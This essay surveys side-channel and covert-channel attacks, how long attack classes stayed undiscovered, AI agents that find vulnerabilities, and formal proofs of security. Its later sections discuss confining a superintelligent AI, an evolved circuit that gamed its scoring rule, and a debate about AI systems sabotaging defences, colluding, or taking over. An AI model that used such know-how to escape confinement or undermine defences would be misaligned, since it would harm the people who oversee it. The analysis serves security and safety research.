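Unlike tests, a proof can show that a system has no leaks, within its assumptions. The developers of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel (a microkernel), proved that it behaves as specified, down to the binary, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They also proved that it can keep one program's data from another. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), this proof rules out covert channels through any stored state that the kernel keeps track of. It would therefore cover a leak like the disk quota that Jonathan Millen's proof had missed. But the proofs "explicitly do not address timing channels" because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification doesn't model time.

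*Time Protection* (2018) argues that an operating system should control what programs learn from timing, just as it controls which memory they can read. The researchers built this control into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel divides a shared resource such as a cache between groups of programs, or resets it before switching groups. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code would leave traces in the cache.

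Proving that this works doesn't require exact cycle counts, because a program's timing can't depend on another program's secrets if the kernel has divided or reset everything that affects the program's speed. The 2023 work also relies on a scheduler that gives each group a fixed turn, even when the group has nothing to do. This wastes processor time, much as Steven Lipner expected when he discussed virtual clocks in 1975.

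The proof applies only to processors that let the kernel divide or reset all the relevant hardware. If a chip has a hidden buffer that the kernel can't clear, the guarantee doesn't hold. But this condition is now explicit, so engineers can ask manufacturers to meet it and test whether they do.

### Language-model agents

Two projects in 2026 gave part of the search to AI agents. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SCAgent to find out what an ordinary iPhone app can learn about a user's other activities without asking for any permissions. They supplied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with Apple's documentation, a description of the attacker and a list of leaks from earlier studies.

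One agent proposes system statistics or response times that might reveal what the user is doing. Another checks each proposal against the documentation and the limits on ordinary apps. The system then tests the measurement on a phone and keeps it only if it identifies activities at least twice as often as guessing would.

SCAgent found 39 previously unreported measurements across 24 system interfaces. Using only new measurements, it identified with 95.0% accuracy which of 100 apps the user had opened, and with 90.1% accuracy which of 100 websites, so blocking the known leaks would not have stopped the attack. The researchers put the attack in an app disguised as an audio player and submitted it to Apple's App Store. The app passed review, but they didn't release it.

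These are new instances of a known mechanism, because researchers had already used iPhone system statistics to infer what users were doing. SCAgent's more original contribution was exploring apps to find sensitive actions an attacker might want to know about, such as choosing a pregnancy-related option. Earlier studies had relied on people to list these targets.

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that studies processors. The researchers gave it 26 questions, such as whether a chip predicts which memory reads depend on earlier writes, and let it compile and run programs on the chip. The agents design an experiment, write the code, repair it when it fails and interpret the measurements. On questions with known answers, a single attempt was right 81.3% of the time on one commercial RISC-V chip and 83.0% on a simulated one. On another commercial chip,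 the SiFive P550, the system reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions.

ProcReverser saves experts a lot of work on each new chip by measuring conditions already known to matter for Spectre, but it did not find a new attack. In one case, its agents mistakenly concluded that a simulated processor loaded data in advance. They had found that reading memory in order was faster than reading it in random order, and had repeated the test three times, but they never checked whether the cache held data that the program hadn't requested. When the system was required to make that check, it detected no advance loading.

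### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Leo Ducas was one of the designers. Two rounds of expert review over two years had missed the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that its Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped to manage the project.

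HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a rotated copy of a simple grid, and finding the rotation reveals the private key. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could exploit it. Mythos found such a symmetry. One of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it.

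For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The expected running time is three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). Attacking the larger versions is still impractical. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

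Unlike a side-channel attack, this attack needs only the public key, which HAWK's threat model had always allowed an attacker to see. The designers had correctly listed the attacker's abilities but misjudged what an attacker could do with them. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, notes that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and attributes it to a more thorough use of known tools. Anyone can check the result by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that another of the model's results, a faster but still impractical attack on a weakened version of AES, was correct.

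### What automated tests leave out

A testing tool can report only differences in the quantity it measures. The original Revizor measured one of the processor's caches. Its developers argued that this was enough for the speculative attacks known at the time, since each could leak through several channels, but they did not expect this to hold for every future attack. The leak between virtual machines supports their argument, because the tool detected its effect on the cache even though nobody knew its cause.

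Tests can also miss leaks that depend on conditions they exclude. Revizor's developers turned off interrupts and prefetching to get cleaner measurements. GoFetch later used a prefetcher to steal keys, and Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to bypass a Spectre fix. The study of virtual machines left out code that changes while it runs, which VUSec exploited in 2026. It also left out attacks in which one program trains another's branch predictor, the basis of Spectre v2. Developers can add each of these to a test, but usually only after someone has thought of it.

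*Phantom Trails* makes a similar criticism of tools that test chip designs before manufacture. These tools often use templates of known flaws to narrow the search, so they risk finding only similar flaws. The paper proposes detecting the leaked data itself, regardless of the channel it might leak through. Defences can have similar gaps. Cheng, Tong and colleagues found that several of the latest defences against speculative attacks overlook competition for the queues in which instructions wait to run, and that this competition can reveal secrets.

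None of these tools would have discovered that a laptop's whine can reveal an RSA key, or that a processor's clock frequency depends on its data. SCAgent can choose which system statistics to read, but its developers ruled out power consumption, radio emissions and direct measurements of the processor's internals. An agent could search more widely if somebody first decided to connect an oscilloscope or a microphone to it.

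## How long the flaws stayed undiscovered

A flaw's latency is the time between its introduction and its discovery. The table gives four dates for each attack class rather than a single latency, because an agency may know of a flaw decades before the public does, or a published warning may go unheeded for years.

A flaw counts as entering deployed systems when people start using the kind of system that is later attacked. An attack counts as working if its public description is complete enough for a reader to carry it out. A fix counts as having held if nobody has published a way around it for the systems it covers. Some dates are accurate only to within a few years, and another historian might divide the classes differently. The table leaves out the attack on HAWK because nobody had deployed HAWK.

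| Attack class | In deployed systems | First known warning or secret discovery | First public working attack | First fix that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and electrical emanations | By 1943 | 1943, secret | 1985 | 1956, low-voltage circuits |
| Sound | By the 1940s | By 1956, secret | 2004 | 2013, blinding, for RSA keys; none for typing |
| Covert channels | 1960s | 1973, published | 1973 | 2013, proof about seL4, for storage channels only |
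| Compiler backdoors | 1960s | 1974, published | 1983 | 2005, compiling twice |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Early 1970s | By 1974, secret | 1990 | 1977, DES |
| Linear cryptanalysis | 1977 | None known | 1993 | 2000, AES |
| MD5 collisions | 1991 | 1996, published | 2004 | 2002, SHA-256 |
| Timing of ciphers | About 1980 | About 1994, unpublished | 1995 | 1995, blinding |
| Power analysis | 1980s | 1950s, secret | 1998 | 1999, frequent key changes |
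| Cache attacks on AES | 2000 | 1996, published | 2005 | 2010, AES instructions |
| Power saving that alters timing | 2000s | None known | 2022 | None |
| Prefetchers that read data | 2020 | 2022, published | 2024 | 2023, a setting on Apple's M3 only |
| Induced faults in ciphers | 1980s | None known | 1996 | 1996, checking results |
| Faults induced by software | By 2014 | None known | 2017 | 2019, locking Intel's voltage control |
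| Tapping enclave memory | 2021 | 2020, published | 2025 | None |
| Rowhammer | About 2010 | 2012, unpublished | 2014 | None |
| Meltdown | 1995 | 2013, published | 2018 | 2018, page-table isolation |
| Spectre | 1995 | 1995, published | 2018 | None |
| Transient scheduler attacks | About 2020 | None known | 2025 | 2025, updates (2026 for Turin) |

The typical flaw was present in systems in use for about 15 years before the first public attack. The 1995 date for Meltdown is partly an inference, because Google had tested chips only as far back as 2011. Flashpoint's *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes Google as saying that the flaw potentially affected effectively every Intel processor since 1995.

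### Warnings that people set aside

For seven of the 19 classes, someone published a relevant warning before anyone published a working attack. In three of these, the warning came before the affected system was adopted or released. Paul Kocher wrote a one-sentence warning about caches and cipher tables four years before NIST chose AES. Sibert and his colleagues described the cache as a covert channel six months before Intel sold its first speculative processor. Researchers tapped an enclave's memory bus with expensive equipment in 2020, a year before AMD released SEV-SNP.

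In all seven cases, the vulnerable design stayed in wide use until somebody demonstrated an attack. MD5 stayed in use even after Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner step in 1996, and Microsoft was still signing certificates with it when Flame's creators forged one around 2010.

Most of the warnings described something weaker than the attack that followed, so it would be unfair to call all of this negligence. The 2013 work on kernel memory, for example, revealed only the kernel's location. The table also omits published warnings that never led to an attack. Nobody has counted those, so an engineer can't use "seven of 19" to estimate how often a new warning deserves an expensive redesign.

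For six more classes, somebody knew of the problem but did not publish it. For another five, no evidence has emerged that anyone knew earlier. The remaining class is covert channels, where Lampson's warning also described the method.

### Counting bugs in OpenBSD

Nineteen cases are too few for statistics, but researchers have much more data on ordinary implementation bugs, though they have to work out when each one entered the code. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), did this by hand for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched older versions of the source code to find the first release containing each one. If they were unsure, they chose the earliest possible date.

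Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the code when the study began. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had also survived unchanged from the first, so this share doesn't show that the older code was worse. Half of those 87 flaws were found within about 2.6 years of the study's start. The true median time to discovery must be longer, because the flaws had existed for some time before then.

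The old flaws did seem to be running out, since people found 55 in the first three and a half years and 32 in the following four. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and also concluded that OpenBSD became more secure with age, though its newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

However, Ozment and Schechter warned that the number of reports depends on how hard and how skilfully people look, which the reports don't record. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. According to the company, quoted in PC Gamer, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings. OpenAI's models helped find a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD kernel, according to The Hacker News (2026). Judging by their ages, both bugs were already in the code when Ozment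 and Schechter did their count, so the count could not include them.

### Secret exploits and rediscovery

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 exploits from a private group that developed them. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them, not counting any time they had already been in the code. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

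Some exploits were still secret when the records ended, so RAND knew only a minimum for their lifetimes. Statisticians call such records right-censored. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, give as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of flaws still secret and under observation just before date i, and dᵢ is the number that become public on that date. Suppose a group holds ten exploits and two become public in the first year, which leaves a share of 0.8. The records for four others then end, because the group had found them only recently. If one of the remaining four becomes public in the second year, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Throwing out the four incomplete records would leave three secret exploits out of six, or 0.5, which is too pessimistic about how long secrets last.

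RAND also estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate much higher in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The more common rediscovery is, the more an agency endangers its own citizens by keeping flaws secret, because criminals or foreign agencies will probably find more of the same ones.

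Much of the disagreement comes from the samples. Herr and his colleagues could count only reported flaws, many of them in products whose makers pay thousands of people to search, so their data exclude flaws too hard for any of those people to find. RAND's exploits came from one skilled group that had good reason to prefer flaws others would miss, which makes them the better guide to an agency's stockpile. But the lifetimes of those exploits suggest a higher rate for new finds, about 17% a year, since a quarter of them lasted less than a year and a half. The 5.7% describes a stockpile of mixed ages, in which the easier flaws are already gone.

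Both studies used data from before 2017, when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. Their rates may not hold now that several companies run similar AI models over the same code.

### Lifetimes in open-source code

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues automated the dating of flaws. For each repair, their program estimates when the flaw was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers wrote the lines that the repair changed. The estimate for a single flaw can be off by years, but the errors largely cancel over a large sample. They found that flaws lasted about four years on average, from about two in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. The average age of fixed flaws also rose over time, as the code got older.

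These lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw's chance of discovery in the coming year doesn't depend on its age. With an average lifetime of four years, about one flaw in 90 would survive at least 18 years (e^(−18/4) ≈ 0.011). With OpenSSL's average, about one in 13 would. Some very old bugs are therefore to be expected in any large body of code, and a few headlines about them don't show that the usual estimates are wrong.

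The published "lifetime" of a vulnerability may not include the time before it was discovered. Przymus and colleagues report a median of 34 days, but they count from the first public mention of the flaw until a project fixes it.

### The flaws missing from every average

A study of how long flaws went undiscovered leaves out those that nobody has found yet, which tend to last longest. Suppose ten flaws enter a program in 2006, and somebody finds one every four years. Their lifetimes are 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 years, with an average of 22. A researcher in 2026 knows about only the first five and calculates an average of 12. If she repeats the study in 2046, she will get 22, even though the rate of discovery has not changed.

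The Kaplan–Meier estimate can't correct this, because nobody has a list of the flaws that are still undiscovered. It worked for RAND because the group had a list of its exploits, including those that were still secret.

The same bias affects the table of attack classes. For all 12 classes whose target systems entered use before 2000, a public attack took roughly a decade or more to appear. For six of the seven later classes, it took about five years or less. Researchers may well have become faster, since far more of them now study processors. But the longest recent delays are not visible yet, as with the agencies' leads over public researchers, so the recent delays in the table would look short even if nothing had changed.

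Journalists and researchers like to publicise very old flaws, which creates some bias in the other direction. This affects anecdotes more than it affects studies such as Ozment and Schechter's, because they counted every reported flaw they could date.

### Old bugs that AI systems found in 2026

EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. In April 2008 somebody added a faulty length calculation to the part that loads an operating system over a network. An attacker who can reach the machine during that step can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory, and may be able to run code before the operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while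 Secure Boot, the feature meant to prevent this, was on.

According to Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026), the flaw went undetected even though maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it with random inputs. In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package. Early reports mistakenly dated the bug to 2010, when programmers copied the existing mistake into newer code.

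Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it independently in early September with an unreleased model working from the source code alone. If each company had been equally likely to find it at any time in those 18 years, the chance of two discoveries within four months would have been about 4%. As with Spectre, the timing suggests a common cause, here a new kind of tool that both companies had recently acquired. The project published its advisory on 22 October, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

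Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use, together let an attacker without a password run code on a web server. According to researchers at the security company Wiz, the flaws had existed for decades (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that helped find them, traces the idea to 2004, when Stefan Esser discovered a related attack that made PHP run out of memory at a bad moment. In 2020 somebody reported that certain long inputs could exhaust PHP's memory and stop it from cleaning up its temporary files, but nobody thought the report was important.

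An audit in 2024 found the same problem. According to Calif, the developers did not fix it because the auditors had not shown that an attacker could exploit it. *Check Your PHP Version* (David, 2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account, in which a developer saw the first signs that year and the fix then stalled for months. In August 2026 Calif's researchers, working with OpenAI, produced an attack within days. They believed that every major laboratory had already searched PHP extensively with AI. By their account, the breakthrough came from asking questions based on Esser's work from 2004, so a person's memory of that work still helped.

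The oldest of these finds are in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific instruments. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security consultant who says that Cipher, an autonomous research system from the company Causal Security, found four flaws between 14.5 and 31.5 years old in three hours and 49 minutes. He points out that researchers used to need months to learn an unfamiliar system, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on famous products. The EPICS bugs probably lasted so long because few people had looked for them, whereas more had looked for bugs in EDK II.

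Many more such bugs evidently remain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

### From old bugs to undiscovered classes

The EDK II, PHP and EPICS flaws are implementation bugs, not new attack classes. Memory overflows like the one in EDK II were well known long before 2008. The AI systems could therefore search for a known kind of mistake and test a suspected flaw by checking whether the program crashed or ran the wrong code. Their success doesn't show that they could discover an attack class that nobody has described, or that many such classes exist.

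Reviewers missed a familiar kind of mistake for 18 years in published code that they had examined repeatedly. This weakens the case for trusting a design because experts have found nothing wrong with it. Their finding nothing is even weaker evidence that the design can resist an unfamiliar kind of attack, because they don't know what to look for.

Three of the attack classes in the table had a public working attack before 1990. Five more followed in the 1990s, three in the 2000s, four in the 2010s and four so far in the 2020s. In OpenBSD, discoveries of the old flaws slowed as fewer remained. Discoveries of attack classes have not slowed in the same way, though the numbers are small, more people are searching, and engineers keep adding features, such as server enclaves, that create new opportunities for attack. Nobody can estimate from these counts how many classes remain, but there is no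 sign that researchers are close to finding the last one.

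## What the record implies for defence against a more inventive adversary

If unknown attack classes remain, a defence that has survived every human attacker may still fail against an adversary that searches better than people do. Writers on the dangers of very capable AI often argue this way. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Expert reviewers have repeatedly approved systems that later fell to an attack class they had not considered.
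2. More such classes remain undiscovered.
3. A far more capable searcher would find them sooner than people would.
4. Therefore, a record of resisting human attackers is not good evidence that a defence would resist such a searcher.

The conclusion concerns evidence and doesn't predict that any particular defence will fail. It also draws on a history of failures, which leaves out the defences that have held. Nobody has published a practical attack on the mathematics of AES, and the security proof for the one-time pad remains valid. Most of the unforeseen attacks exploited the machines that carried out sound mathematics.

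In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests surrounding a confined AI system with metal mesh, in case it sends radio signals to nearby devices. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) relies less on the history of attacks. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, for instance by adding guards around a password file. Someone with a security mindset looks for a short argument that the system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, and so stores only hashes of the passwords. According to the dialogue, this takes more than a talent for spotting flaws. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's fictional expert thinks a security mindset matters most for very new kinds of system, whose builders have no established practices to copy.

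### How much a faster search matters

The danger from a faster searcher depends heavily on how many attack classes are left to find. Since 1990, researchers have published the first working attacks for 16 of the 19 classes in the table of dates, or about 0.43 a year. Suppose that new classes keep arriving at random at this rate, and that one in 20 of them would break a particular system. (The one in 20 is a guess.) Over a 20-year deployment, the expected number of attacks that break the system is 0.43 × 20 × 1/20 = 0.43. The chance of at least one is

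1 − e^(−0.43) ≈ 35%.

If the search goes ten times as fast, the expected number is 4.3 and the chance is 1 − e^(−4.3) ≈ 99%.

This calculation assumes that the supply of new classes never runs out. Suppose instead that only ten remain, all equally hard to find, and that people currently find them at the same total rate. Each class then has a 58% chance of discovery within 20 years, and the chance that at least one discovered class breaks the system is

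1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.58)¹⁰ ≈ 25%.

A search ten times as fast would almost certainly find all ten, but the chance of breaking this system would rise only to 40%. More searching could not raise it further, because there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten would break the system.

| Classes still undiscovered | Chance of a break in 20 years, at the historical speed | At ten times the speed |
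|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 35% | 99% |
| 100 | 34% | 95% |
| 10 | 25% | 40% |

The three cases look much alike at the historical speed, so past discoveries can't show which is closest to the truth. Engineers also keep adding features, which create new classes of attack. And a more capable searcher might find attacks that people would never have found, which are left out if it is treated as only a faster one.

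### A circuit that became a radio

Even an unintelligent search can find a physical channel that nobody expected. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer program designed circuits by trial and error. The program connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, measured each circuit's output, and combined the best circuits to make the next generation. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, running at 25,000 cycles a second. The program had no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing.

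Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to score well during each two-millisecond measurement. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits had been grounded through the oscilloscope measuring them, and stopped working when he unplugged it. One oscillator stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

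Bostrom uses the evolved radio as an example of a search meeting its formal goal in a way nobody intended. It is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence about security, because nobody had tried to keep radio signals out and the circuits didn't extract any information from them. The program also had to test real circuits. When the researchers simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulations did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't discover a new kind of sensor, because it contains only the physical effects its programmer chose to include.

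### Experiments, slow attacks and footholds

People who discovered new attacks have often needed experiments too. A Bell researcher noticed spikes on an oscilloscope, and Yoongu Kim's group tested 129 memory modules. An adversary that could reason but not run experiments might not have predicted either weakness, however clever it was.

But other attacks began as theory. Karger and Schell described the compiler backdoor without building one, and the Bellcore team worked out on paper how to exploit a faulty RSA signature. Experimenting on a processor requires no other equipment, and a program that can run code and read a clock can do such experiments itself, as Revizor did. Denying an adversary equipment therefore protects much better against a new radio or laser attack than against a new cache attack.

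Many hardware attacks are also slow. At the speed of Trujillo and Yan's attack, copying 100 gigabytes would take almost 600 years. But copying a key that might unlock all of that data would take only seconds. Attacks tend to get faster after the first publication, as those on Cloudflare's service did.

Spectre, Rowhammer and most cache attacks also require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. This is an obstacle for an outsider, but not for a cloud customer or a program that its owner is trying to confine, because both already run code there.

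### Attacks outside the laboratory

If hardware attacks were very useful, criminals and spies would presumably use them. The public record varies widely by class:

| Attack class | Known use outside research |
|---|---|
| Radio, electrical and acoustic emanations | Soviet and British intelligence, against embassies |
| Tampered compilers and build tools | Virus writers and spies, since 2009 |
| MD5 collisions | Flame's forged certificate, around 2010 |
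| Timing | Reportedly against a pay-TV card by about 1994; owners of Xbox 360 game consoles in 2007 |
| Induced faults | Pay-TV pirates in the 1990s; Xbox 360 owners from 2011 |
| Radio, sound or heat across an air gap | None confirmed; known malware used USB drives |
| Rowhammer | None confirmed |
| Meltdown, Spectre and related attacks | None confirmed |
| Tapping enclave memory | None confirmed |

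Pay-TV pirates and console owners had the device but not its keys, and manufacturers had made ordinary hacking difficult, so timing and fault attacks were worth the effort. Someone who wants data from a company's server can usually steal a password or exploit an unpatched bug, and has little reason to spend weeks on Rowhammer. The lack of known cases is therefore reassuring about today's criminals, but it is weak evidence about what an adversary would do without those easier options. If AI tools help developers remove most ordinary bugs, attackers may turn to hardware more often.

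Some attacks would also go unnoticed. A program that times its own memory reads usually leaves no log entry. Flame's forged certificate was valid for more than two years before investigators discovered the malware.

### What physics rules out

Physics limits how much even the most inventive attacker can learn. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. When the signal is much weaker than the background noise, the maximum data rate is proportional to its power. Suppose a leak can carry at most 50 bits per second to a receiver ten metres away. At one kilometre, 100 times as far, the same receiver can get at most 50/100² = 0.005 bits per second, or 432 bits a day. An attacker could raise this limit with a larger antenna, but not with better analysis.

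However, 432 bits a day is enough to send a 256-bit key in about 14 hours, if malware inside the machine keeps transmitting. The calculation also covers only the route through the air, whereas signal lines carried plaintext from Bell's mixer far beyond the Army's zone. A defender can use physics to calculate how much escapes by a particular route only after somebody has thought of that route. A shielded room gives better protection because it blocks radio signals in general, including those that nobody has discovered.

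### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can protect people from a superintelligent adversary, because even such an adversary cannot do what is provably impossible. They propose letting untrusted AI systems write programs, along with proofs that the programs meet a specification. People would control the specification and the proof checker, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. This division of work is practical because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The checker for one proof system, Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python.

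Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a system without a proof of safety must be unsafe. Gödel's completeness theorem states that if a claim holds in every model of a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find out how. This argument works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but it doesn't establish that they describe the real machine, just as the one-time pad's proof didn't describe Bell's mixer.

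The two men recognise this difficulty. They call for formal models of the hardware and of the adversary's abilities, and for devices that sense heat, radiation or magnetic fields and erase their keys if somebody tampers with them. But they name Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's SGX as examples of secure hardware, four years after the Plundervolt attack extracted keys from SGX. The choice illustrates how easily people can overestimate the hardware that a proof relies on, although the two men do not claim that SGX is provably secure.

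Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. He adds that a proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine matches it. The Soviet technicians who altered typewriters for the Moscow embassy exploited this gap. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical device would require intensive, continuous inspection.

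His argument is most convincing against ambitious guarantees. He doubts, for example, that anyone could prove a DNA synthesiser harmless, because the proof would require simulating its products' effects on whole human bodies for years. Supporters of proof answer that they want narrower guarantees, such as proof that a synthesiser can't make listed pathogens, and that they would design systems to be easy to verify.

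Keeping a chip from leaking its keys is a narrow goal of this kind, and two MIT doctoral theses made progress towards it. Athalye (2024) developed a way to rule out timing leaks across hardware and software together. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, worked on proofs for hardware whose specification includes timing. Designers can add a channel to the model once they know of it, but Lau notes that researchers keep discovering new timing attacks.

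Even verified software can fail because of something outside its proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer tested a compression program that had been proved correct in the proof system Lean and found a memory overflow in Lean's supporting code. Buterin (2026) collects other cases in *What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*. In one, the verified C compiler CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for their 16-bit fields, because its model of the processor left out the limit.

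An older example is a cipher that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979, with a proof that reading its messages was as hard as factoring the public key. Ron Rivest pointed out that the same proof gave attackers a way to factor the key if they could trick the owner into decrypting a few chosen messages.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". This seems a smaller danger than leaving known physics out of the proof. None of the attack classes in the table of dates required new fundamental physics, and engineers had understood electromagnetism for decades when Bell sold its mixer.

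A correct proof still removes a huge number of ordinary bugs, which most attackers use today. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, such a proof leaves an attacker with side channels and differences between the specification and the world. This narrows what inspectors have to check. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly supports formal verification but objects that many papers over-claim.

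### Whether defenders can keep pace

Defenders can use better search tools too. In 2025, an AI system from the company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months, according to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security. Seven teams in a US government contest found 54 new vulnerabilities with four hours of computing.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders strongly. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin accepts that an attacker would find many bugs if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder. But he argues that if everyone has such tools, developers can run them on each program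 before release and fix what they find. He expects bugs to survive mainly in unimportant software and where people can't say precisely what they want, rather than in the systems that keep people alive.

Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of the most carefully written code, but that figure came from an AI-generated survey and deserves little weight. In his 2026 essay he adds that AI can now write programs along with machine-checked proofs, and he describes the current flood of vulnerabilities as a difficult transition to greater safety.

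Searching for flaws before release matters a great deal, because the attacker may not yet have access to the product. Suppose instead that a product has been released with five serious flaws, and that the attacker and defender search equally well. Either side is equally likely to find each flaw first, so the defender has only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of finding all five first. If the defender searches ten times as fast, the chance is (10/11)⁵, or 62%. These figures ignore repair time. In early November 2026 Anthropic still knew of no patch for most of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed.

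Buterin's argument depends on no one getting far ahead, and he says defence becomes unrealistic if someone does. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks even a six-month lead may be too much, because the stronger AI could sabotage the defences or find a strategy the defenders had missed. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months might not matter much, since an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can name and prepare for. He added that if all the best AI systems were on the same side, they could deliberately supply poor defences. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's post, doubted that people build protective AI ahead of a threat, and cited the lack of any AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

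Buterin's case is persuasive for ordinary bugs, because developers know what to test for. It is weaker for unforeseen attack classes, because automated tests miss whatever nobody thought to measure. Hardware is also harder to repair, so a defender who discovers a flaw like Rowhammer first may still have to wait years for replacement chips. Buterin calls for much better verification of hardware, with factories designed so that people can check what the factories make.

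### What each defence assumes

Removing a secret from a machine is the best protection against unforeseen attacks, because the machine can't leak what it doesn't hold. The defender doesn't need to know the attack methods, but does need to know where every copy of the secret is. Removing a machine's connections similarly requires finding all of them, including power lines, USB drives, maintenance staff and deliveries. Soviet embassies removed such connections by using manual typewriters. Both measures make a computer less useful, since people usually want it to use its secrets and communicate.

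Keeping attackers at a distance relies on signals fading and on the defender controlling the space in between. The hidden antenna that an American officer found in Japan was inside the zone he was supposed to control. Distance also does not stop an attacker whose program is already on a networked machine.

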